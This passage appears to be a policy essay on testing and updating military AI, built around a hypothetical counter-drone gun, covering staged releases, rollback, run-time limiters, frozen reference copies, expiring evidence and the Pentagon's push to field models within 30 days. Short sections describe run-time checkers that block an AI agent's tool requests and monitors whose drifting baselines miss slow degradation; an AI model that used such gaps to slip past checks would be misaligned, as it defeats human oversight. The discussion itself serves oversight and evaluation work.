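The Department of War instruction promotes automated testing with every code change and directs operational testers to accept validated automated results as evidence if they have "sufficient operational fidelity". That condition matters here because saved pictures do not show how a crew responds to the new model's mistakes. The gun would still need some live passes with soldiers at the display, and the number would depend on how closely the two versions agree.

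Automated tests catch faults in the model and its surrounding software, because both go through the contractor's release process. They would have missed the camera and threshold changes, which people made at the base outside that process. Computing time costs less than collecting and labelling pictures of rare aircraft. The equipment shortages at the F-35 mission data laboratory showed that the quality of such tests is limited by the laboratory that runs them.

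### Releasing the model to one base first

Suppose twenty bases have the gun and each sees ten friendly aircraft a day. The new model has passed its tests, but it would still wrongly recommend firing on 1 percent of these aircraft. If every base loads it at once, there will be about two wrong recommendations a day. If investigating the first one and recalling the model takes a week, about 14 more will follow. If only one base has loaded the model, the expected number of wrong recommendations in that week is 0.7.

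A limited release therefore reduces the harm done between the first sign of trouble and the recall, but it does not make the trouble appear sooner. At one base, it would take 30 days of passes without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Crews at the other nineteen bases would keep missing the new drone during that time, which may be the largest drawback of a limited release.

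If the first base to receive the release has the new camera and the others have the original, a good month there is weak evidence of how the release will perform at the others. Crews must also report wrong recommendations that they reject, or the contractor may conclude that there were none. Porter and colleagues recommend a related approach, fielding a system with only its least risky functions at first. They base this on reasoning about test problems and do not present it as a proven military method.

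If the release goes badly, the base can reload the earlier model, provided somebody kept the file and it still runs on the current software. The gun would then have the old model, the new camera and the lower threshold, which nobody has formally tested together, and it would again miss the new drones. To recover the tested configuration, maintainers would also have to restore the original threshold and find an original camera.

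A system with memory is harder to roll back. Richard and colleagues note that restoring a saved state discards what the system has acquired since. A naval system restored to last Monday's state might lose a false inference along with four days of correct sightings.

If a base doesn't already have the earlier version, delivering it in wartime can also be slow, as it was for the corrected Patriot software. Storing a copy at each base requires few resources, but practising the reload takes the gun out of service for a while.

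### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Some protection can work independently of the model. An integrator could add a small program, called a limiter, that checks each recommendation before it reaches the display. If the radar places the object inside a corridor reserved for helicopters, the limiter would block the recommendation. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems includes this kind of run-time protection among its test methods, along with isolating critical code from the rest.

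Testers can check the limiter by feeding it artificial recommendations. If they send it 3,000 recommendations to fire on objects in the corridor, for example, and it blocks them all, this evidence remains valid after the retraining, because the limiter treats a recommendation the same way whichever model produced it.

The test evidence for the limiter remains valid only if the limiter and its inputs are unchanged and no new software path bypasses the limiter. If the base moves the gun to a truck and nobody enters the new position, the limiter will protect the wrong part of the sky. Replacing the radar could cause the same problem.

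Evidence that the limiter works also doesn't establish how often the gun would wrongly fire. Suppose 90 percent of friendly passes are inside the corridor, and the old model wrongly recommended firing on 1 percent of all friendly passes. If its mistakes were spread evenly, the limiter would block those inside the corridor, and the gun would fire on 0.1 percent of friendly passes. A new model that made the mistake on 12 percent of passes would raise that figure to 1.2 percent, even if the limiter worked perfectly. If the new model's mistakes were concentrated outside the corridor, the figure could be as high as 10 percent.

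The limiter also has a military drawback. A hostile drone inside the corridor is safe from the gun, and an enemy who discovers this will fly drones there.

Similar limits are possible for AI agents. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that inspect a model's requests to use tools and block any that break a rule, such as one requiring prior authorisation. In one design, engineers formally verify the rules before deployment, so each action then needs only a quick comparison. This works for precise rules, but nobody can write a comparable check for whether a plan serves the commander's intent, which is too vague for formal proof. Evaluations of such checkers have so far covered a narrow range of operating conditions. Someone the researchers interviewed also described a trade-off between a run-time classifier's speed, accuracy and cost.

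Conventional run-time protection has a good military record. The F-16 fighter has a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, then takes control and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This success only partly carries over to the gun, because terrain stays where the map shows it, while a friendly helicopter may leave its corridor.

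### Approving a range of changes in advance

If the enemy changes drones every few months, the board will keep receiving the same request. It could save time by approving a retraining process just once, along with the tests each new model must pass. Richard and colleagues list such plans among the possible ways to renew evidence, and cite 2024 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

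US law has provided for these plans since the end of 2022. A manufacturer submits one with its application to sell a device. For a device that uses AI, the plan describes the intended modifications, assesses their risks, and sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release later versions without applying again, as long as they stay within the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

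For the gun, a plan might allow the contractor to retrain the same network on more drone pictures, without adding classes. Each new model would have to make no errors on 500 withheld pictures of friendly aircraft and recognise at least 90 percent of the new drones. A model that failed, or that needed a new class, would go back to the board. This plan resembles Gregory Allen's proposal for the senior review of autonomous weapons.

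The comparison with medicine has several limits. An enemy may redesign a drone to fool a sensor, whereas tumours do not change their appearance to fool a scanner, so test criteria that were demanding in January may be easy to meet and irrelevant by June. A gun crew may never learn what a distant object was, while a hospital can often check a diagnosis against a later biopsy. An armed service may write the plan and judge the results for a weapon it urgently needs, but the FDA is independent of the manufacturers.

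A manufacturer's plan covers the manufacturer's own changes, so the gun's contractor could follow its retraining plan perfectly without knowing that a technician had fitted a different camera. An agreed plan should therefore state the camera types and threshold range for which it is valid.

Writing the plan takes more work than approving a single update, so it is worthwhile only if updates are frequent. The closest military practice is probably the US Air Force's standing procedure for mission data files. It has made updates fast, but this does not show that the files were accurate.

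### Frozen copies and expiring evidence

Once the new model is in service, the programme should keep an exact copy of the released version, including its software and settings. Richard and colleagues call this copy a frozen reference twin. At intervals, testers give the same sample of live inputs to the fielded system and the copy, and measure how far their outputs differ. Richard and colleagues propose this method for agents that accumulate memory. After six months at sea, the naval system's software might be unchanged, but it would have accumulated memory that the copy lacked, so a difference in outputs would show the effect of that memory.

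The gun has no such memory, but a copy would still be useful. If a field engineer lowered the threshold without telling anyone, the gun would start recommending fire on pictures where the copy did not. But comparing the two would not reveal the effect of a new camera, because the copy would receive the same altered pictures and make the same mistakes. It would also not reveal a new enemy drone that neither version recognises. To catch a camera problem, a technician could photograph a standard target each month and compare the picture with one taken at release.

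The copy has to stay fixed. Some monitoring programs compare current behaviour with a recent average, and Richard and colleagues warn that such a baseline can absorb slow degradation. For example, if false alarms rise by 2 percent a week and the monitor reports only weekly rises above 5 percent, it will never report the increase, even though false alarms will be almost 50 percent more frequent after 20 weeks.

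Testers must also allow for ordinary variation between runs, and they need storage, computing power and a secure way to bring data back from the field. Richard and colleagues found no validated standard for how much change should prompt a new test or a return to an earlier version. Many of the methods they survey have been published only as preprints and have not been tested in command and control. Classified programmes may have gone further.

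Old evidence can also remain in the file after everyone has stopped checking whether it applies. Richard and colleagues propose stating in advance the conditions under which evidence expires, and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. These conditions can be events as well as dates. For example, the evidence about friendly aircraft might expire when somebody changes the model, the camera type or the threshold, or when the gun and its reference copy give different results on more than 1 percent of recordings.

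A date is still useful as a backstop because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change. But, as with yearly testing, the gun could be in use for months on evidence that no longer applied. A shorter period would reduce that risk but require more testing of guns that had not changed, and the right period cannot be calculated without knowing how often unrecorded changes occur.

The owner also needs authority to act when the evidence expires, by ordering tests, restricting the gun's use or formally accepting the risk. If the owner can extend the period with only a signature, the evidence will look current even though no one has collected new data.

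## Whether changes in the field should wait for testing

When crews report that the hypothetical gun is missing drones, someone has to decide whether to lower the alarm threshold that evening or wait for testers to examine the change. US rules require some testing after a change to such a weapon, but they allow wide discretion over how much and how soon. Some officials would rather make changes quickly and learn from the results, while many testers want evidence before anyone relies on the changed system.

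### The case for changing first

An enemy who keeps losing drones to a gun will alter the drones, and an outdated gun can get people killed, just as a faulty update can. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold cut missed drones from one a day to one every five days. If testing the change takes 30 days, the base will miss 30 drones instead of 6. A safety review that counts only the harm done by updates leaves out the 24 extra drones missed during the delay.

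Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that AI updates may have to happen "in hours and days, not months and years". He expects that AI without regular updates during a conflict will become outdated and end up worse than having none.

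Combat also supplies data that no test range can, including data on whatever the enemy has just started using. A range may have only a few captured drones and some simulated jamming. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that Ukrainian forces receive more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, which AI analyses.

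### Drone updates in Ukraine

According to Euromaidan Press's *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Ukraine has retrained publicly available AI models on combat data. The resulting systems steer a drone over its last 100 to 1,000 metres without needing constant manual control or a stable link to its pilot. The article cites a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, which found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

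Crews change hardware near the front as well. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how swapping components can turn the same small drone into a bomber, a reconnaissance aircraft or a radio relay. The Pioneer's *How Ukraine’s front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* reports on a crew from the 127th Brigade that tests and fine-tunes its self-made interceptor drones while waiting for Russian attack drones. These soldiers integrate, maintain and test their drones on the same night. They test their changes quickly and on the spot, without an independent evaluator.

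The improvement in hit rates is impressive, but it comes from comparing drones with and without AI guidance. It doesn't show whether frequent updates work better than occasional ones, or how much would have been lost by waiting a week for testing. Hit rates also leave out how often drones struck something they shouldn't have.

Any gains may also wear off as the enemy adapts. Euromaidan Press quotes Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology accelerator Brave1, saying that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Enemy countermeasures are a likely cause, though he was probably describing drones in general rather than those with AI guidance. Public accounts are much vaguer about how often Ukrainian units update their models. Shanahan's "hours and days" is a forecast of what AI will need, so it doesn't show how often units update them now.

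AI guidance was also rare when Bondar published her figures. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought had it, and that Bondar believed the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still considered a revolution in battlefield AI some way off (*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). Both reports are more than a year old, and much may have changed since.

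The Ukrainian example is most persuasive for cheap attack drones flying towards enemy positions. If an update fails there, the usual result is a lost drone and a missed target. The gun, however, is at an air base where friendly helicopters take off and land, so a bad update could kill the people it is supposed to protect.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

US policy has moved towards making changes before testing them. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it does not estimate either risk (Department of War, 2026).

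The strategy directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that forces can deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Meeting this target becomes a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs to run on a government network. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth has said that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

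The board could presumably waive most of the rules that would apply to the gun, including the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 and the manual on testing AI-enabled systems, because both documents are department policy. GAO explains that a statute requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve operational test plans for major acquisition programmes, and the board could not waive that requirement.

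The 30-day target leaves some room for testing. It calls for a delivery schedule that makes deployment possible within 30 days, but it doesn't order the deployment of every model regardless of test results. In that time, testers could compare an old and a new model on thousands of saved cases. Preparing and running a trial in which analysts discover the new model's mistakes, as Maven's users had to do when the Pentagon replaced Claude, would be much harder.

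Removing tests might not save much time. A commentary in War on the Rocks reports that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months. It adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month target without specifying which office would check that the models are reliable. It also reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

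The strategy does provide for learning from use by requiring measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect. But a popular and useful model can still make rare, serious mistakes that these measurements might not reveal.

### The case for testing first

Suppose the lower threshold leads the gun and its crew to fire on one friendly aircraft in 500, and ten friendly aircraft pass the base each day. The base could expect to fire on about seven friendly aircraft a year, but the first month would have a 55 percent chance of passing without an accident. After such a month, with crews stopping more drones, the commander would have good reason to call the change a success.

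Combat reports also omit many of the cases that testers most need, such as distant objects that a crew never identified. Autonomy can make this worse. The BBC article describes an AI-assisted drone that nobody could jam because it neither sent nor received signals. Such a drone also can't send back video of what it struck, so even 50,000 video streams a month are not a representative sample.

It also matters how many units receive an update. When a Ukrainian crew adjusts its own interceptors badly, the damage is mostly limited to that crew. If a contractor sends a bad model to every base with the gun, every base has the same fault at once, and an enemy who finds it at one base can exploit it at the others.

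Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the two most recent Senate-confirmed directors of operational testing before the 2025 cuts, argue for more testing in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They warn that a good demonstration or a contractor's glowing report can create false confidence by hiding a flaw that only independent testing would find. They also dispute that testing slows adoption. In their view, commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know, so skipping tests may delay the use of equipment even if it is fielded sooner. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and a commander under attack may use whatever is available.

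Schmidt and Guertin's later paper with John Robert, *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), gives more concrete examples. The Navy updated the Aegis combat system's software on a ship at sea in 2024, which shows that fast delivery is possible. In an experiment under Project Overmatch, a Navy networking effort, a new capability also reached users quickly over the air, but checking that it worked with other systems on a large scale took much longer.

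Simulation can't easily close that gap. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Air & Space Forces Magazine about an autonomous dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When researchers put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot, the novel manoeuvres that had excited them were often the reason the pilot switched it off. Only a test with people aboard could have shown this problem.

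But testing can come too late to be of much use. Schmidt and Guertin cite the simulator built to test the F-35 in combat scenarios too costly or dangerous to fly. Its developers underestimated the work, abandoned the first design and started again. By the time the simulator was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and the faults it helped uncover were more expensive to fix.

According to GAO's December 2025 report, testing often gets blamed for delays because programmes start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how tests will go, and the tests then expose the problems. GAO also criticises the Pentagon for bringing in testers too late and for not requiring most major programmes to test in repeated cycles with feedback from users.

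GAO therefore wants earlier and more frequent testing. The Pentagon agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The report's evidence comes from programmes that take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so it has little bearing on whether a field engineer can change a threshold immediately. But it does weaken the claim that testing is the main reason new equipment arrives late.

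### Cuts to the operational test office

The argument for testing first assumes someone is available to do or check the testing. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

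Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they count different things. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's count of 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says 106 of them were filled. The posts in GAO's breakdown by unit add up to 89, perhaps because the breakdown omits some. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the number of people instead of posts, which was 94, including 82 civilians.

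| Count | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, full count | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Authorised civilian posts, breakdown by unit | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The office later regained some of these posts. Its oversight list also shrank, but the staff cuts do not explain the whole reduction, since Breaking Defense also cites cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

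The memo also ended contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses received notice terminating all its tasks for the testing office. The institute managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. The letter from Warren's office cites GAO's finding that by February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding.

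The armed services' own test organisations still run the trials, so the cuts mainly reduce independent scrutiny of those trials. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but staff told GAO that it had also raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The staff know the work but had reason to dislike the cuts, and nobody has yet publicly traced a faulty weapon to those cuts.

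Outsiders will find it harder to check. On 30 July 2026, the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card to see them. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses.

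The Pentagon's worry is reasonable because AI is good at combining scattered facts. But adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, and POGO (2026) has put an archive of them online. The larger effect may be on future reports. The law requires the Director to send Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing. Greg Williams of POGO, quoted in The Straits Times, says that a 2011 law also requires online publication. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation from Hegseth.

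### Testing in proportion to possible harm

One compromise is to require more testing for changes that could do more harm. Wallin supports something similar, because he worries that the Pentagon will move too slowly if it tests an AI system for personnel paperwork by the same criteria as a weapon.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should wait for testing. Lowering the gun's threshold takes ten seconds at a menu and could lead the gun to shoot down a helicopter. Rewriting the map display might take months without putting anyone in danger.

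A commander can also make a change less dangerous by limiting when it applies. Suppose the base lowers the threshold only between midnight and 5 a.m. and keeps all friendly aircraft on the ground during those hours. The main risks are then wasted ammunition, stray rounds and tired crews, so a brief check that evening might be enough. Before the base used the lower threshold by day, an analyst would run recordings from the new camera through the system and count the friendly aircraft whose scores fall between the old and new thresholds. Crews would also need a trial with the extra alarms.

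Someone has to estimate the harm a change could do before it is tested. A commander who badly wants the change may underestimate the harm, and a tester who would get the blame for an accident may exaggerate it. A short list of changes that always count as dangerous, including any that could add recommendations to fire, would make both errors less likely.

### Emergency changes that expire

The commander could also authorise the lower threshold immediately but only for a fixed period, such as 14 days, during which the gun would miss about 11 fewer drones. After that, crews would have to restore the old setting unless testers had produced evidence for keeping the new one. The public text of the January strategy sets no such time limit on the Barrier Removal Board's waivers.

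The two-week period is useful only if someone collects evidence during it. About 140 friendly aircraft would pass in that time, and even if the gun recommended firing on none of them, the true rate of wrong recommendations could be as high as 2 percent. The absence of accidents would therefore be weak grounds for renewal. To renew, the commander should have to show the results of a replay and a crew trial, or openly accept the risk for another two weeks.

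Expiry can also be dangerous. If the software automatically restored the old threshold during an attack, crews would suddenly get fewer alarms without knowing why. It would be safer to warn them a day ahead and make the change between shifts. But the old setting will still miss a drone a day, so commanders will be under pressure to renew the emergency setting, and repeated renewals could make it permanent.

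### Testers in the unit

Shanahan suggests testing AI in the unit during a war instead of sending every update back to a central facility. He imagines soldiers who have passed a demanding course and wear a patch showing they are qualified to test AI.

A tester at the base might find that the threshold is the wrong thing to change. Someone with access to the gun could find a misaligned camera in an hour, while testers at a distant laboratory would see only that the gun was missing drones.

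Schmidt and Guertin come close to the same idea. They propose that units receive small updates, try them against AI-generated scenarios and run prototypes alongside proven systems, always in a controlled and reversible way. Shanahan warns that it is risky to rush AI into service for fear of losing to China. The two sides are closer on this than the language about speed and blockers suggests.

Embedded testers would be less independent, though. If a tester reports to the commander who wants the lower threshold, refusing could hurt the tester's career. Reporting to a separate test organisation would help, but it would need staff while the Pentagon has been cutting them. Each tester would also see only one base, so a fault that appears once in 1,000 passes might look like bad luck at each of twenty bases until someone combines the reports.

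### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Much of this dispute is about measurable facts, such as how quickly enemy drones change, how often an update causes a serious new fault, and how much of a delay comes from testing and how much from security approvals and contracts. Armed forces could answer these questions fairly well by recording the dates and results of their own updates.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect records. Suppose one missed drone in 20 kills one person, and a friendly helicopter carries four people. During a 30-day wait for testing, the 24 extra missed drones would kill 1.2 people on average, and about 300 friendly aircraft would pass. Lowering the threshold before testing would therefore save lives on average if it caused crews to shoot down fewer than one extra friendly helicopter in 1,000 passes.

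This break-even point depends on counting all deaths equally. An officer who considers a death from friendly fire twice as bad as a death from an enemy attack that wasn't stopped would set it at one in 2,000, and no trial could show which weighting is right.

The base also could not find out in time whether the gun's rate is above or below the line. At ten passes a day, it would take 300 days to collect the roughly 3,000 clean passes needed to show a rate below one in 1,000. Saved recordings could narrow the range much sooner, but they would not show how tired crews respond to five times as many false alarms. Someone therefore has to decide while the rate is still unknown, and much of the argument is over who has the burden of proof. Supporters of speed would allow the change unless there is evidence of danger, while supporters of testing would hold it back until there is evidence of safety.

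A change can also endanger people other than those it benefits. The lower threshold protects everyone at the base from drones, but the helicopter crews, who may belong to another unit, take on most of the added risk. Better test data would not settle whether the base commander has the authority to make that choice without asking them.
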